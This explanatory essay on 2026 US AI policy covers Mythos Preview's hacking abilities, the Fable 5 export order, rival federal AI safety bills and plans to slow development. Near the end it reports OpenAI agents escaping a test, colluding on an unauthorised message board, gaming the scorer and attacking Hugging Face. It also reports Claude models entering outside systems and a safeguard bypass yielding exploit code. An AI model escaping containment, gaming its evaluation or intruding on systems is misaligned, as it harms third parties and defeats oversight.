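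Security researchers complained that the report focused on how useful Claude was to intruders and offered defenders very little, according to The Stack. Reports like this normally list technical traces of the attack, such as network addresses, so that other organisations can check whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic published none, so outsiders couldn't confirm the attribution to China or the figure of 80 to 90%.

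Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation after Anthropic reported an AI-driven online espionage plot. Yann LeCun of Meta told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. LeCun said Anthropic was using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

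The report was an odd choice for that purpose, because the hackers had used a closed model made by Anthropic. It partly supported Amodei's 2023 argument against open models, because Anthropic had noticed the abuse and closed the accounts. But no restriction on open models followed. The researchers' complaint about missing evidence was stronger than LeCun's theory about motive, and would have been just as strong if Anthropic's motives were entirely good.

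### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model for general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not selling. Citing the system card, Rathod (2026) reported that the model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, and solved every challenge in the security benchmark Cybench at the first attempt. Rathod pointed out that existing benchmarks could no longer measure how capable the model was.

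Anthropic therefore also tested the model on real software. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete, working attacks, which Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes.

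The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and called it "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model completed 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises and was the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, and the institute found that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

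This was much better evidence than Amodei had offered the Senate in 2023, because a government body had chosen its own tests and published results that included the model's limits. Software flaws are also easier to verify than a model's knowledge of biology, because the software's maker can reproduce them and has to fix them. Techdirt reported that by mid-May, Microsoft's engineers were racing to repair weaknesses that Mythos was finding at an unprecedented rate.

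### Project Glasswing and the sceptics

Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that make or depend on important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, according to Anthropic (2026).

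In the week of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest American banks to discuss the danger. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked for ten weeks with the White House's cybersecurity and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies as the administration developed its policy.

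Some observers suspected that the warning was marketing. At one of Microsoft's meetings in May, an engineer asked whether Mythos lived up to the hype. The suspicion was reasonable, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also implies that it is very good. Holding it back cost Anthropic two months of general sales of its best model, but the company also received enormous publicity, and its partners included some of the world's largest software buyers. The restricted release was therefore only moderately convincing evidence for the warning, and the institute's tests are a better reason to believe it.

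Another objection was that much smaller models could find the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE reported this within days, after showing small, cheap models the relevant pieces of code. Finding a flaw that way is easier than searching a whole operating system without knowing where the flaw is. In June a research firm made a similar claim about GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, replied that GLM-5.2 and several other public models could spot many of the same flaws, but that nothing suggested GLM-5.2 could combine flaws into working attacks on its own, as Mythos could. The sceptics were right that the ability to find flaws was no longer rare. That made the danger more widespread, but it did not show that Anthropic had exaggerated what its model could do.

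### The June executive order

The administration opposed AI regulation in 2025, but by the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, was suggesting that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. President Trump was due to sign an order in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony because he feared it would slow American companies competing with China.

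He signed a milder version on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a process with four main parts:

- Agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities.
- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
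- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order covered only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had modest hacking skills would fall outside it.

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, helped soften the order. He obtained the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, another economic adviser, also pushed for a clause stating that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limited only the order, so agencies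 kept their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either version to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models,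 according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and is a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic ran the same tests on other models, several less capable ones identified the same flaws, and every model tested produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

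Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders supported it. The security expert Alex Stamos told Tech Policy Press there was no evidence that Amazon had got Fable to do anything other public models could not. His interviewer added that independent researchers who analysed the report had concluded it fell short of the worst case. Anthropic was now making the argument sceptics had made in April, that weaker models could find the same flaws. The argument was more persuasive in June because the question had changed from what the underlying model could do to what one bypass had let it do.

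Officials still had some reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so only safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, and Anthropic itself had said that somebody would probably get around all of them eventually. But the same risk had existed three days earlier, when Anthropic released Fable 5 after weeks of testing its safeguards with the US government and the UK institute. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. That argument is hard to dispute, since no developer knows how to build safeguards that never fail.

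### Doubts about the legal basis

Export law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the department's use of this power against Anthropic as legally "novel and uncertain", for two main reasons. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a specified group of countries, but his order covered nearly all foreigners. It is also doubtful that a user who sends Fable a question receives an export. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but the user sees only an answer, not the model's weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

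The department's best reply would be that those answers are enough for distillation, the danger Anthropic had described to Congress for much of the year. The company's own evidence could therefore help justify an order it thought was unlawful or at least badly founded. The legal technology company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A review might have brought in agencies that had tested the model.

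### How the models came back

On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It withdrew the remaining controls four days later, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), but he did not explain how anyone had measured this.

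Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The public had only the company's account of this. Earlier in June, the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

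Anthropic also promised the government more than it had before, offering earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. It would contribute tests and tools for officials to use across the industry. This support would help an agency that is short of staff and computing power. But officials who test Anthropic's competitors with Anthropic's tools would come to depend on its view of what is dangerous. Wagner thought a sincere company could gain control over a regulator in this way.

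### The limits on GPT-5.6

Lee (2026) recalled in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that many people wondered in June whether the administration was singling out Anthropic. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. TechSpot, citing The Information, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration would approve customers case by case.

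| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Form | Export control order | Request |
| Threatened penalty | Criminal and civil | None announced |
| Who kept access | Nobody at first; approved organisations could use Mythos 5 after two weeks | A small group of approved partners |
| How it ended | Both models returned after 19 days | Approval for a broad launch after 12 days |

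OpenAI complied, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, since it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

### A licensing system with secret rules

Adam Conner wrote that article for the Center, a left-leaning think tank, in August, and returned to the subject in Lawfare that October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. He argued that several steps had together created it, and that they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who may see it early and when a company may release it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar conclusion in June in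 *What Should Be Done* (2026).

This description fits June and July well. A company needed the government's permission to offer its best model, and two companies in a row had to wait for that permission. But the system lacked most of what makes licensing tolerable. The licence Altman requested in 2023 would have come from an agency created by Congress, with tests that developers knew about in advance. In 2026 Anthropic learned of the standard after allegedly failing to meet it, from a letter that did not detail the danger.

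A published framework might have fixed some of this, but the administration kept secret the one it completed by early August. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text and for records of the framework's legal authority and the chosen "trusted partners". On 30 October the government told the group that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages and including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government refused despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

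The administration has a good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model to score well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn what the government fears most. That reason does not justify secrecy about the framework's legal authority. As Conner pointed out, outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. The second question matters in Europe, where the EU's cybersecurity agency waited until September for access to Mythos 5.

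### Capture or political conflict

The critics of 2023 would see regulatory capture here. A leading developer announced that its model was dangerous, officials became alarmed, and new controls on models followed. Some evidence supports the critics. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies had seen the secret framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. Small developers can't prepare for rules they haven't read. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treated Mythos Preview as proof that AI now needed binding regulation, and Anthropic published a proposal for a federal law at the same time. According to Fortune (2026), one critic accused the company in August of wanting strict rules that only it could easily meet, an accusation an Anthropic executive called "complete and utter nonsense".

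But the theory does not explain the order of 12 June. Anthropic lost its two best models for almost three weeks and, as Kahn argued, gave customers in Europe and elsewhere a lasting reason to arrange alternatives, including open models. No company would plan that to gain an advantage. Even LeCun took Anthropic's side on this point, comparing the ban to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). Carpenter and Moss's definition requires policy to move towards the industry's interest, but the order gave more discretion to the president and his officials. Anthropic had wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in a statute, and the government blocked its models without one.

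Capture is more plausible in the later work on a scale for the severity of bypasses. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and hopes it will become the basis for industry-wide rules. One of its four criteria is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools. This is a sensible question, and defenders of open models asked it about biology in 2024. The bypass that got Fable 5 withdrawn would also have scored low on this criterion. Anthropic invited other developers to join, but Kahn noticed that OpenAI was not in the original group. Before adopting the scale, the government should ask companies outside the group, and researchers with no stake in any of them, to try it on real cases.

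The other common explanation is political. Anthropic had sought limits on how the military could use Claude, and since February the Defense Department had been fighting in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were not especially frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The weak technical evidence, the sudden letter and the absence of an interagency review all fit this explanation.

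The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are evidence against the theory that the government intervened because of its quarrel with Anthropic, since OpenAI had signed a contract with the Defense Department and was on much better terms with the administration. The order of 2 June is also evidence against it, because it shows that officials were already worried about hacking in general. They might have restricted OpenAI's model partly to look consistent, but a simpler explanation is that they intervened because they feared hacking, and the quarrel may explain why they threatened Anthropic with prosecution but only made a request to OpenAI. No public evidence settles the matter, and the withheld records might not either, because they concern the framework rather than the June letter.

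Whatever the motive, the order changed what a developer can expect when it reports danger. Anthropic had told the government more about its model's hacking abilities than any law required, and had let officials test the safeguards before release. OpenAI had also shown the government its plans and its model's capabilities before launch. Both then had to hold back their products under rules they could not have known in advance. Fear of such delays could make developers less candid, the same problem Karnofsky saw in Anthropic's old pause commitment. Clear rules would reduce this problem because a company could predict the consequences of an honest report.

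## Rival drafts of a federal AI safety law in 2026

Anthropic published a proposal for a federal AI safety law in June 2026. A Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which addresses many of the same issues. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Readers can therefore compare what a leading developer asked for with what legislators had already proposed.

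### The proposal of June 2026

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted Congress to regulate them much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Anthropic's proposal had four main elements:

- Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
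- The government could block a model if it judged, in light of those tests, that the risk in one of the four areas was unacceptable.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights, regularly test their own defences, and work with the government against the most capable attackers.
- Developers would have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

A government agency or private organisations could do the testing. The government would authorise and inspect private testers, which would follow set standards. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

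The proposal went well beyond the state transparency laws. Amodei added that even stricter rules might soon be needed if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes. Anthropic (2026) admitted in the full proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, that it was more confident about some parts than others.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft in June. It would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), while LawAI considered it the best attempt yet at a federal framework. In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose duties increase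 with the size of the developer.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; normally report every three months on risks from internal use |
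| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois and checks whether a company follows its own framework. The licensed evaluator would also judge whether the framework is good enough, a judgment the state laws mostly leave to the developer.

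However, the bill defines "good enough" loosely. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass, although many people exposed to the danger would object.

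An evaluator would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the evaluator another seven to say whether the response was adequate. Very large developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for offences such as refusing access, failing to report and misleading the department, but not for rejecting the evaluator's advice. Unless the danger is imminent, an evaluator would have to rely mostly on publicity, since developers must publish redacted copies of the reports.

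The bill would give evaluators a good reason to be strict. Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill for licensing evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes licensed evaluators, welcomed it for the same reason.

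Its definition of a safety incident is also broader than California's, because loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this to cover any model that breaks out of its testing environment, which would include the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in sources other than general-purpose AI models. A developer therefore could not claim the exclusion by pointing to an equally dangerous rival model. This would keep a series of small increases in danger from escaping the law, as they could if each new model were compared only with the one before it. Oddly, Commerce could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If companies learned to build dangerous models below those thresholds, Congress would have to pass another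 law to cover them.

### Where the two bills differ

Anthropic's draft came out on 16 October. The table compares the FRONTIER Act with the draft as described in Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), and Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

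| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations that Commerce licenses after examining their methods and independence | Organisations that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who pays the evaluator | The developer hires it, under conflict-of-interest rules that Commerce writes | The developer may pay, if the payment does not depend on the result |
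| Can the agency write rules? | Yes, including minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments | It cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
| Harm needed to block a model | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Dangers that count | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models; escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from control |
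| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| State law | Preempts rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Preempts the same subjects and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Some features that alarmed readers of Anthropic's draft also appear in the FRONTIER Act. Both bills take their threshold for harm from California law, and both prevent other federal officials from suspending a model on the same grounds. The FRONTIER Act explicitly names the president among those officials.

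The two bills differ less on preemption than Anthropic's critics suggested, but the difference is still important. Both would displace most of what SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws require, and both leave child-safety laws alone. The FRONTIER Act's preemption, unlike the June draft's, has no expiry date. But the Act would let state attorneys general receive federal safety reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. A state could probably also still ban unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's legislature first tried to do, because such a ban is not among the three subjects the Act preempts. Under Anthropic's draft, neither a state legislature nor a state court could stop a model for being unreasonably dangerous.

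### A dangerous model under both procedures

Suppose that on day 0 an evaluator concludes that a model already on sale can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and that users can easily get around its safeguards.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by day 3. The Secretary can suspend the model that day without warning the developer if he explains in writing why the danger is too urgent for a warning. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately disobeys could go to prison. The order also applies to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the developer could not use distillation to avoid it.

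The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has another 30 to decide, which takes the case to day 43. At the hearing, the Secretary must present his evidence and justify the order. He can then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it if he makes a new finding of danger. If he issues no final order, the suspension ends by day 48. The developer can go to court only after a final order, except to argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. The model could therefore be off the market for 40 days before a judge examines the evidence. The court may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

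Anthropic's draft would give the evaluator 72 hours from the end of its assessment to report an imminent danger, so Commerce would again know by day 3. But Commerce could not itself suspend the model. It would have to build its own case and take it to a judge, who would decide every question without deferring to either Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a suspension would cause the developer, its users and the public. The model would stay on sale until the judge acted, which might take a day in an obvious emergency or weeks if both sides brought experts who disagreed.

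A mistaken suspension under the FRONTIER Act could cost a developer 40 days of sales, while a mistake under Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous model in use for those 40 days. Suspending the model first makes more sense, because money can make up for lost sales but not for a pandemic. The FRONTIER Act would be fairer, though, if a judge could review the first suspension within a few days. Neither procedure could recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

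### The critics

Hashim, writing for the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that Anthropic's commercial interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. A sensible judge would consider both, since the danger is the reason for the petition, but the wording would still help the developer's lawyers.

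Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law. This is the most damaging criticism, because Anthropic had presented its proposal as a way to give the government more power over dangerous models. The criticism is plausible for state courts, which the draft would exclude, but harder to judge for the federal government, because nobody had established whether its existing powers allowed what the Commerce Department did in June.

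Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected self-certified evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Evaluators would face the same pressure under the FRONTIER Act, because developers would choose them there too. But an evaluator that gave in to it could lose its licence under the Act, whereas Anthropic's draft did not include licensing for evaluators.

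Hashim's other main objection was that the draft could not adapt. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators, and states could not do so instead, so any improvement would need another act of Congress. Anthropic was in a poor position to defend this inflexibility, because its co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help within a year, and Amodei's June essay complained that legislation moves far too slowly for AI.

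### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic had reason to fear giving officials too much discretion after the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its two best models in June. EFF, a digital rights organisation, wrote that the administration had repeatedly singled out the company for "arbitrary, heavy-handed rules and sanctions". Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary who suspended a model would also decide the first appeal. A hostile Secretary could keep a model off the market for longer than the 19 days Anthropic lost, but would have to allege an imminent catastrophe and notify Congress within three days.

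This explains why Anthropic wanted a judge involved, but not why it dropped standards for evaluators. An administration might abuse a licensing system by approving only evaluators it liked, but Congress could prevent this by writing minimum standards into the law. Anthropic had proposed in June that the government authorise and inspect evaluators, so the draft was weaker than both the company's public position and the FRONTIER Act.

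In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft did not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. This weakened the defence further because, if he was right, the draft would not have protected Anthropic from the power that the government used against it in June. It would mainly have restricted the new power to stop a model because it was dangerous. Cimino compared the court procedure to the one for urgent workplace hazards. Mowshowitz replied that a judge can halt a workplace hazard without first notifying the employer, and that a frontier model could cause irreversible harm.

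The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act requires a company to describe its security but leaves the level of protection to later regulations and evaluators. The draft's improvements mattered, particularly since OpenAI's models had escaped from tests twice that year.

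Cimino promised to revise the wording on preemption, which he called "not precise enough". He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure that developers can shut down their models. He was also open to lowering the threshold for harm. He offered only further discussion of the burden of proof in court, which was one of the critics' main complaints.

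Anthropic's accounts of the draft are hard to reconcile. In October a spokesperson told Politico that it represented the proposals in the June framework and called them sensible policies on which Congress should act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). On 7 December Amodei said his team had gone too far by producing what looked like a complete bill, at the request of some congressional offices. He had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He took responsibility for the mistakes and agreed that the preemption language was too broad.

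Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, plausibly had not read the discussion draft. But congressional offices received it when they asked what Anthropic's ideas would look like as law, and they could not have known that he considered it less than a first draft.

### Other developers and Congress

In June, OpenAI published a framework for federal regulation that opened with the prospect of AI systems that accelerate their own development. In a critical commentary, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that this opening made AI policy a matter of national security, in which the state takes on most of the work and the leading companies remain indispensable partners. It also found the framework more specific about displacing state laws than about measuring danger. OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar weakness here, since both were clearer about limiting regulators than about the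 standard a model should meet.

Some in the industry thought even the first Obernolte-Trahan draft went too far and complained of its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That draft already included licensed evaluators. The industry's resistance makes it unlikely that the FRONTIER Act is an attempt by large developers to burden small ones. The act's heaviest duties also apply only to companies with billions in revenue, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's supporters advertised as a benefit for smaller innovators, according to his office.

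The Senate considered a separate bill that autumn to make safety reviews mandatory, but one senator's objection stopped it. The Senate can pass a bill without a formal vote only if nobody objects, so the outcome is little evidence of how many senators would have supported the bill.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law either, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Amodei renewed his appeal for federal rules at the end of November, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic.

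### Influence and strong rules

Hashim's article challenged the claim that leading in AI gives Anthropic influence in Washington, which it will use to obtain strong safety rules. Anthropic's draft is the clearest evidence against that claim so far. Two members of Congress had already introduced a stronger bill, and nobody had forced Anthropic to offer a weaker one.

Cimino's best reply was that some members of Congress will not support any AI law unless it also limits regulation. Passing a weaker law can do more good than proposing a stronger one that fails. But the FRONTIER Act already offered those members preemption of state law. Anthropic offered them more, and gave up licensed evaluators and the agency's power to set standards for those evaluators. Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic's draft would become the starting point for negotiations. A legislator who wanted weaker rules could now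 argue that even the company most associated with AI safety did not ask for more.

Anthropic's record in the states is better. In the same December statement, Amodei said the company had pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key part in the Illinois law, according to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Most of this is the company's own account, but it publicly supported the Illinois audits. The federal draft would have replaced those audits with checks by unvetted evaluators.

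No legislature has adopted the draft, so it does not count as capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. If Congress had passed it unchanged, the result might have come close to strong capture, because the public would have lost several state protections in return for a federal system that could rarely stop a model and could not improve without another law. The new security rules would have offset some of that loss.

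Bullock argued in December that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying reasonable things about safety legislation, and that people should now judge the company by its actions. Amodei answered that for a serious legislative effort he would read every word twice and spend weeks in Washington. He promised to lobby personally in the coming months. The revised draft will show whether Anthropic restores the inspected evaluators it proposed in June, and whether it accepts that officials may suspend a dangerous model before a court rules.

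## Proposals to slow AI development and the White House accord of 2026

While the FRONTIER Act was in committee in the autumn of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on how fast AI advances. Amodei published one set of proposals in September. Six companies then signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. On 30 November, Amodei published a fuller set of proposals, and OpenAI's leaders published theirs the same day. Amodei based much of his case for slowing down on an incident at OpenAI that summer.

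### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when a large group of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of the test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let three researchers from outside AI safety organisations investigate: Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days on the company's premises and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026.

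The agents ran in separate test environments, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a short summary that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, not one or two as previously believed.

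This is stronger evidence of danger than anything Amodei offered the Senate in 2023. The victim was another company, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, and outsiders saw some of the internal records. The investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

But OpenAI decided that the investigation would cover 7 to 13 July, which left out the May incident involving RubyGems. The researchers studied how the agents behaved, and finding out what managers knew would have required a different kind of inquiry. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported in September that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. No agency had the role that a federal agency has after an American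 plane crash, when it decides what to investigate and can demand the airline's records.

Other developers had similar problems on a smaller scale. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

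### Amodei's plan of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is hard to check because it concerns what such agents could do, and he did not say how likely it was.

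Amodei's other concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building their successors. Although outsiders can test whether each new model is better than the last, they cannot easily tell how much of the improvement came from research done by AI. On that point, Amodei relied on what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about themselves.

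He also wrote that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. Yet he had told the Senate in July 2023 that a substantial slowdown might be necessary. Perhaps he meant then that a slowdown was acceptable if safety tests required it, not that it was a goal in itself. His argument for 2026 is more convincing, since researchers can now study models that cheat and hack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

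His plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
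3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

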